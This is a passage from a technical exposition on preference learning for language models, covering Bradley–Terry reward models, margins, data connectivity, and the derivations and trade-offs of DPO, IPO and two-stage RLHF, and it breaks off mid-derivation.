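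Conflicting votes eventually balance. With three votes for poem A and one for poem B, their gradients cancel when $3\,\sigma(-d) = \sigma(d)$, which happens at $\sigma(d) = 0.75$ and a gap of 1.10. If there is only one vote, its weight $\sigma(-d)$ shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap. This may partly explain why *Llama 2* trained its reward models on the data only once, after finding that longer training could overfit.

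### A constant for every prompt

Suppose we add some number $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss also stay the same. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the constant can be any function $c$ of the prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. If a goldfish poem scores 2.0 and an answer to a separate tax question scores 1.0, we can't tell from raters' votes within each prompt whether the poem is the better answer.

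Shifting all the scores by a single amount, as Ouyang and colleagues did, fixes the overall average, but each prompt's own level remains free.

The missing constants don't change which policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, because adding $c(x)$ to the reward for a prompt raises the average reward on that prompt by exactly $c(x)$ whatever the policy does. They also don't change which of several answers to the same prompt has the highest reward.

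Scores are harder to interpret when they are compared across prompts, for instance to keep the best-scoring answers in a large dataset, or when they are held to a fixed cutoff. *Llama 2* used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and switched to the safety score whenever that score fell below 0.15. Comparisons alone can't justify such a cutoff, and *Llama 2* checked it against safety labels. About 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

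In practice the levels carry some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four answers each, which raters had graded for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of all answers that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average grade of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

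The two largest drops came from models trained on pairwise comparisons, so even those models had learned something about which prompts had better answers. This is probably because the same network scores the answers to every prompt. If it learns to score accurate answers above inaccurate ones to the same prompt, it will also give higher scores on prompts whose answers are all accurate.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added a term to the loss that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average grade. With a network of 1.7 billion parameters, the kept answers were 0.12 points better than those of a matched model without the term, although the matched model ordered answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). Most reward-model benchmarks measure only within-prompt accuracy, so they would rank the matched model higher even though it is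 worse for this job.

Another option is to ask raters whether each answer exceeds each of two fixed standards of quality. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that these two yes-or-no labels determine the level of every score and how much reactions to each answer vary. The model in that paper estimates both the scores and this variation.

Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to *different* prompts, which the Bradley–Terry formula allows. They expect such answers to differ more in quality, so raters should make fewer mistakes. In their example, raters pick the better of two answers 67.5% of the time, and this rises to 72.5% if the variance in quality doubles. The argument assumes that answers to all prompts have utilities on one common scale, but it's hard to know what a rater would mean by preferring a goldfish poem to a correct tax calculation. Still,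 *ResponseRank* notes that without some such link between domains, there is no basis for comparing their utilities.

### How the loss entered language-model training

Some earlier machine-learning work used Thurstone's normal curve. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani's *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005) represents the unknown utility by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and links it to choices through the normal curve, as in Case V. Statisticians call a model with this link a probit model. Sun and colleagues derive both logistic and probit reward models. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to *learning to rank*, a field in which researchers trained search engines on people's explicit judgments or clicks.

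Christiano and colleagues used the logistic curve in 2017. They cited the Bradley–Terry model, the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and the Elo system for rating chess players. Their raters compared clips one or two seconds long, and a clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards at each moment.

They also changed the formula to allow for careless mistakes. In the ordinary model, the chance of an upset falls towards zero as the gap grows, but a person can press the wrong button however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

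$$P(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

Here $d$ is the first clip's score minus the second's, and predictions always lie between 5% and 95%. The error term matters most when a vote contradicts a large score gap. If the model puts the rejected clip 5 points ahead, the ordinary loss gives the pair a weight of 0.99. The error term reduces that weight to 0.11, so the vote has little effect. This protects the model from raters' slips but also makes it slower to correct its own confident mistakes. The loss formulas for InstructGPT and *Llama 2* have no such term.

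Raters could also call two clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues dropped the incomparable pairs and counted each tie as half a vote for each clip. In the ordinary formula, the loss for a tie is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$, which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the language model GPT-2. They showed raters four pieces of text at once and asked for the best, so that raters got more use out of the time they spent reading the prompt. The loss came from Luce's rule for four options. If the rater picks option $b$,

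$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. When all four scores are equal, a training step raises the chosen text's score with weight 0.75 and lowers each of the other scores with weight 0.25. Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which can fail when some of the four texts are near-copies.

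About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or vividly descriptive style, but summarization took 60,000. The choices were noisy. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and with their hired raters only 38% of the time on positive style and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairwise comparisons and used the loss in its now standard form. They trained their raters closely, and the raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Their paper describes the reward model's output as the log odds that a summary is the better one, and they used this output directly as the reward for training the policy.

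Ouyang and colleagues split the InstructGPT rankings into pairs and at first shuffled all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overfitting by training on all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The network then processes each answer only once, and a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with six.

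Splitting a ranking into pairs is an approximation. For the three poems with scale values 9, 3 and 1, treating the three pairwise results as independent gives 11% of the total probability to circular outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by scoring the ranking as a whole. According to Lambert, the Starling models used a loss of this kind.

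The *Llama 2* team asked raters how much better their chosen answer was, on a four-point scale, and added a *margin* $m$ that was larger for stronger preferences:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, a pair with a score gap of 2 has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training pushes its scores further apart. The team found that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers clearly differed.

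With a margin in the loss, the gap between two scores no longer gives the log odds of a choice. If all four goldfish votes had a margin of 1, the scores would settle 1.78 apart instead of 1.10. Someone who read that gap as log odds would conclude that raters prefer poem A 86% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

A fixed margin has a meaning if raters can declare ties. When two answers have equal scores and the margin is 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of winning. The remaining 46% is the probability of a tie in a model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley–Terry model with ties to preference data for language models.

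*UltraFeedback* (2023) also used a margin, equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. Meta dropped the margin in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because it helped less as the data grew. Meta also removed pairs of similar answers, and for some prompts it had people edit the chosen answer to improve it, which gave a ranking of three answers. Lambert reports that none of the many variants of the loss has become standard, and that developers most often keep only which answer was preferred, not how strongly.

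### What makes the fit reliable

A network can score any answer, but its scores may be wrong. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with this loss converges to the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed set of features, and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

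The theorem also gives a rate. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is now the number of features, $\beta$ measures how smooth the reward is, and $\alpha$ describes a further regularity condition. Take $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$. With five features, ten times as much data cuts this factor by 64%. With 4,096 features, it cuts the factor by about 0.2%. So the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data that developers actually have. Perhaps only a few combinations of features matter much.

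We recover a score gap by converting a probability back into a gap. When the probability is near 0% or 100%, a small error in it becomes a large error in the gap. Mistaking 50% for 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that comparisons should be between answers that are fairly close in reward.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, find that learned scores more easily put two answers in the right order when the true gap between them is large. They call these gaps margins, but they are properties of the answers, unlike the margin in *Llama 2*'s loss. An error of 0.5 in the estimated gap can reverse the order of two answers that are 0.3 apart, but not of two that are 2 apart. This is compatible with the earlier result that close pairs are better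 for measuring the size of a gap, because ordering two answers is a different goal.

The error in the estimated gaps depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call *connectivity*. Imagine two reward functions that agree on every pair in the data but disagree about the answers we care about. The data can't tell us which is right, so connectivity is zero. More generally, let $f$ and $g$ be any two reward functions that the network could represent, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the gaps they assign to a pair. Connectivity is

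$$\lambda = \inf_{f, g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs in the data}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{answers of interest}}\big[f - g\big]}$$

where the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The symbol $\inf$ picks out the worst case, in which $f$ and $g$ disagree a lot about the answers of interest but hardly at all on the compared pairs. The bound on the squared error of the gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

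When each item has its own separate strength, connectivity depends only on which items are compared with each other. Suppose we want to score nine answers to one prompt using eight comparisons. If we compare them in a chain, each with the next, the formula gives a connectivity of only 0.14, because errors build up along the chain. If we compare one answer with each of the other eight, it gives 1.13. Spreading comparisons evenly over all 36 pairs gives 2.25. The choice of pairs can therefore matter a great deal even when the number of comparisons is the same.

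In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues changed how often high-scoring and low-scoring items appeared as the loser. Strongly favoring either kind lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. When they chose the losing items to maximize connectivity, accuracy improved only if the true gaps were already large enough.

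They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on prompts from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The SHP model beat the first two despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues credit its higher connectivity. This fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence. The PKU-SafeRLHF model did slightly better than the HH-RLHF model with about a quarter of the connectivity. The first two datasets focus more on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. The UltraFeedback model also had the advantage of being tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on. The correct answers in the test came from another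 reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

Reinforcement learning makes coverage harder to maintain, because the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared. The *Llama 2* team collected new comparisons every week, using its latest models, to keep the reward model accurate on the kind of answers they wrote. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all comparisons at the start of training instead. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

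## Direct preference optimization: the same choice model without a separate reward model

Two-stage RLHF needs a second network as well as fresh comparisons, and its reinforcement-learning stage can be unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) eliminated that stage. They solved the policy-training problem analytically and used the solution to rewrite the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy's probabilities.

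### The derivation

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Two-stage RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

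$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this expression into $J$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

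The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The two-poem example from the start confirms this. Poem A scored 1.10, poem B scored 0, and the reference policy wrote each half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, $Z = 0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5$. The best policy writes A $4.5/5 = 90\%$ of the time, and its total is $0.5 \log 5 = 0.80$, as in the earlier table.

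With real answers nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ that we are training, and putting the difference into the usual loss, gives the DPO loss:

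$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the implicit reward. Computing the loss requires the probabilities of two known answers under the policy and the reference model, so the policy doesn't have to generate any answers during training.

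The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because the choice model uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. It is another arbitrary per-prompt constant that comparisons cannot determine. It would also cancel with Thurstone's normal curve, but not in a model of how raters grade single answers, because a grade depends on the level of the reward.

Rankings work too. In the Plackett–Luce model every term contains the same factor $Z(x)^\beta$, which cancels between numerator and denominator. For a ranking of $K$ answers from best to worst,

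$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

Like the four-option loss used for GPT-2, this version assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, so rewriting the reward this way loses no generality. The theorem assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, which isn't true of real language models.

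### One pair in numbers

Return to the four goldfish votes, three for A and one for B, with $\beta = 0.5$ and an evenly split reference policy. Training starts in the first row of the table:

| How often the policy writes A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Gap | Predicted preference for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.55 | 63% | 0.59 |
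| 90% | 0.29 | −0.80 | 1.10 | 75% | **0.56** |
| 99% | 0.34 | −1.96 | 2.30 | 91% | 0.67 |

The loss is lowest at 90%, which is where two-stage RLHF also ended up.

The gradient for one comparison is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

This is the reward model's gradient with $\hat r$ as the score, so the most weight again goes to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model could degenerate.

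A policy can have a correct implicit reward and still not usually write the better answer. Suppose the reference policy had written A 10% of the time and B 90%. The loss would still be lowest at a gap of 1.10, which multiplies the odds of A over B by nine, from 1 to 9 to even. The policy would then write B half the time, although raters prefer A three to one.

The loss also doesn't constrain the total probability of the two answers. Suppose the reference policy gives A 2%, B 4%, and the rest to other poems. If training moves A to 1% and B to 0.1%, the loss on a vote for A falls from 0.69 to 0.20, even though A is now half as likely. The lost probability goes to poems that no rater compared. For both reasons, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that good agreement between implicit rewards and raters does not show that the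 policy writes better answers.

DPO still performed well in its first tests, which used models with at most six billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. When people compared the two models directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

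### When every rater prefers the same answer

Under Bradley–Terry, a 99% preference means a reward gap of 4.60, and a unanimous preference an infinite one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects the KL penalty.

If a share $p$ of raters prefer A to B, the best policy's odds of writing A over B are the reference odds times

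$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With an even reference policy and a strong penalty of $\beta = 10$, a 99% preference for A raises the policy's probability of A only from 50% to 61%. At a 100% preference the factor is infinite, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy, and B gets zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$.

A few raters will often agree unanimously even though preferences in the wider population rarely are unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time. With one vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous. An answer that has lost its only comparison has an estimated win rate of zero, so the fitted policy should give it zero probability.

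A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it is *underfit*. Developers regularize it or stop training early, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Developers can also stop DPO early, but then the policy's distance from the reference depends on when they stop as well as on $\beta$.

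Azar and colleagues also object to maximizing log odds, even when the preferences are known exactly. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds as much reward as raising one from 50% to 67%, and it seems strange to value the two improvements equally.

### IPO

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself as the reward. Let $w(x,y)$, the answer's Borda score, be the average probability that raters prefer $y$ to another answer drawn from the same source as the answers in the data. By the derivation above, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{w(x,y)/\beta}$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, and the penalty still constrains the policy when the votes are unanimous.

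To train on votes, let $h$ be the change in the log odds between the two answers:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

For the best policy, $h$ equals the difference in win rates divided by $\beta$. One vote doesn't reveal a win rate, but Azar and colleagues prove that fitting $h$ to the votes themselves by least squares gives the same policy on average. The target is $1/\beta$ when the first answer wins and 0 when it loses. Each vote counts once in each order, and the two squared errors combine into a single one with a target halfway between:

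$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The proof requires the two answers in each pair to be independent draws from the same distribution, but it doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. Widening the gap on a pair always lowers that pair's loss under DPO, whereas under IPO the loss rises again once the gap passes the target.

$\beta$ is on a different scale in each method. This table uses $\beta = 0.23$ for IPO so that its result matches DPO's at $\beta = 1$ when 75% of raters prefer A. The reference policy again gives A and B equal probability.

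| Raters who prefer A | Policy writes A: DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 55% | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems. In one, the data held a single vote for each pair of three possible answers, with no cycle. The DPO policy learned to always write the winner at every penalty strength they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. Those policies had a free parameter for each answer and trained for 18,000 steps. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts and usually sees the data only a few times, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction in which DPO training moves a language model than of how far it moves it.

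Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) provide some evidence from real language models in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, so the preference was certain by construction. On held-out questions, the model answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 47.2% with IPO. Training on the general UltraFeedback data instead gave 27.1% and 31.7%. The first difference is tiny, but accuracy doesn't measure how far a policy has drifted, which was the original worry.

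Like DPO's loss, IPO's loss controls the ratio of two answers' probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference, as *Preference as Reward* (2023) points out. IPO's fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's preference. With $\beta = 0.23$, IPO multiplies the odds on a unanimous pair by about nine, so if the reference policy favored the worse answer by 20 to 1, the trained policy still favors it by about 20 to 9. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still give the rejected answer the higher probability.

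*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free" and notes that a version trained on fresh answers is equivalent to one of the game-based methods. IPO drops the logistic curve, but it still gives each answer one number and doesn't take the rater's identity as input.

### When DPO and two-stage RLHF agree

If the policy can represent any distribution over answers, every reward function has a best policy, and the reward function's Bradley–Terry loss equals that policy's DPO loss. Minimizing one loss therefore minimizes the other. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and training with a separate reward model give the same policy even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. In this ideal case, a wrong choice model affects both methods equally.

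Wills and colleagues measure that exposure with a quantity they call *triangle-curl*. Take three answers and let $f(y,y')$ be the true log odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. If the log odds are differences between scores, then going round the triangle must give

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

Triangle-curl is the average squared value of the left-hand side over random triples. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model.

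Preferences can fail the test without being cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. The ordering is consistent, but the log-odds around the triangle sum to $1.10 + 1.10 - 1.10 = 1.10$, not zero. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 68%, 68% and 82%, and neither more data nor a larger network will improve it. Wills and colleagues bound the avoidable loss by two terms, one for the network's limits, which shrinks as the network grows, and one for triangle-curl, which does not.

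The methods give different results when the policy is too limited, even if Bradley–Terry is true. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, and that which reward counts as closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. They give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a reference policy that writes each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and writes the answers in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't favor answer 1 more without favoring answer 2 less.

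Now suppose nearly all the votes compare answer 1 with answer 3. DPO raises $\theta$ until the implicit gap between those two is right, and this pushes down answer 2, the best of the three. With $\beta = 10$ the results are:

| Answer | True reward | Reference policy | DPO | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
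| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited, clean data. Two-stage RLHF does better because it first learns all three rewards and only then optimizes this policy against them. If most of the votes had compared answers 1 and 2, DPO would have reached almost the same policy as RLHF.

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the general theory covers only large $\beta$, where the policy stays near the reference. Still, any language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a free parameter to the score of each answer in the training data. A penalty steers these parameters towards changes in reward that would not alter the best policy the model can represent. In the exam experiment, AuxDPO scored 52.0% and DPO 46.6%; after training on UltraFeedback, they scored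 39.3% and 27.1%. That comparison didn't include two-stage RLHF, so the gains don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF.

A limited *reward model* has the opposite effect. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods by true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and perfect training:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
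|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy is too limited** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well. In that case, collecting new comparisons on the policy's own answers during DPO training can outperform both methods, but it can fail to close the gap between them when only the policy is limited.

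Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they instead trained only the last part of the reward model. DPO also did better when they restricted both, probably because their reward model was weaker than their policy.

They think the policy, rather than the reward model, usually falls short. A reward model scores a finished poem, but a policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for the first word has to reflect how good the poems that begin with that word tend to be. That depends on the reference policy as well as the reward, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

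The same argument suggests that DPO needs more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model can reach a squared error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$. They cite a finding that 4–8% of features can be enough for an effective reward model. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 1,700, so the advantage is a little over a factor of two, ignoring constants. Getting this advantage requires a training method that searches for the few features that matter. The standard loss doesn't do this, and the version of the search that is practical to compute has a slower guaranteed rate. Even so, in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the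 data shrank.

None of this fully explains DPO's early success. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on writing positive film reviews, DPO outperformed PPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that had the true reward. The theory assumes perfect training in both stages, but in practice reinforcement learning can fall well short of that.

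### Which later losses keep the logistic model

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, survey the many direct methods that followed. Write $z$ for the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers:

| Method | Loss | Logistic choice model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | Yes |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\text{gap} - \gamma)$, where the score is $\beta$ times the average log probability per token | Yes, with a margin $\gamma$ |
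| ORPO | A term comparing the odds of writing each answer, plus imitation of the chosen answer | Keeps the curve, but not DPO's reward |
| IPO | $(z - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | No |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\, 1 - z)$ | No |
| KTO | Separate losses for answers labeled good and bad | No, and it needs no pairs |

SimPO and ORPO also use no reference policy. With SimPO's margin, as with the one in *Llama 2*, the fitted gap is no longer the log odds of a vote.

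On a unanimous pair, SLiC-HF's loss is flat once the gap passes 1, so the pair stops affecting training, while IPO's loss pulls the gap back to its target. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, keeps falling as the gap widens, and SimPO has no reference policy to constrain the model.

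## What the fitted reward means when the model is wrong

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry reward to any set of votes, even votes that no reward could explain. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Each rater is consistent. A 60% majority prefers A to B and to C, so A is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote.

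If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.13 for A, 1.35 for B and 0 for C. So B wins. The predictions are wrong by about 16 points on every pair, and more votes would not improve them:

| Preference | Raters | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 44% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

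Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the first answer in a pair, and let $q$ be the share that the model predicts. The average loss on that pair splits into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{depends only on the raters}}+\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The second part is the KL divergence again, this time between two probabilities instead of two policies. It is zero only when $q = p$. Pukdee and colleagues add this up over a whole dataset and show that, apart from constants, the loss for a prompt is

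$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y,y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big)$$

where $w(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that involve that pair. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters' preferences, and a pair counts for more if raters compared it more often.

When some Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, every term can be zero at once and the weights make no difference, given enough data. When none does, the weights can determine which answer wins. These are the fitted rewards for the same raters under four schedules of comparisons:

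| Pairs that raters compare | A | B | C | Predicted preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 1.13 | **1.35** | 0 | 44% |
| All three, A–B twice as often | **1.26** | 1.22 | 0 | 51% |
| Only A–C and B–C | 0.41 | **2.94** | 0 | 7% |
| Only A–B and A–C | **0.41** | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, but A overtakes B once raters compare those two more than 1.75 times as often as each of the other pairs. Filtering a dataset also changes the weights, as when Meta removed pairs of similar answers from the Llama 3 data.

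Data can also fit the model perfectly for reasons unrelated to anyone's utility. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit is exact whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are independent draws from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the winners to its probability among the losers.

For example, a developer might pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always label the strong model's answer the winner. Suppose the strong model writes one poem 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the weak model writes each of them 10% of the time. When these two poems are paired, the first is labeled the winner 75% of the time. The fitted gap is 1.10, the same as for the goldfish votes, although no person has read either poem.

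### Why B wins: the Borda score

B wins because it has the highest Borda score, the average win rate that IPO uses as its reward. A scores 0.60, B scores (0.40 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675, and C scores 0.225. The fitted rewards follow the same order, which a theorem guarantees when every answer has its own free reward parameter.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the developer picks the two answers in each comparison independently, and picks answer $y$ with probability $D(y)$. With unlimited votes, the loss is

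$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

Differentiating with respect to one answer's reward gives

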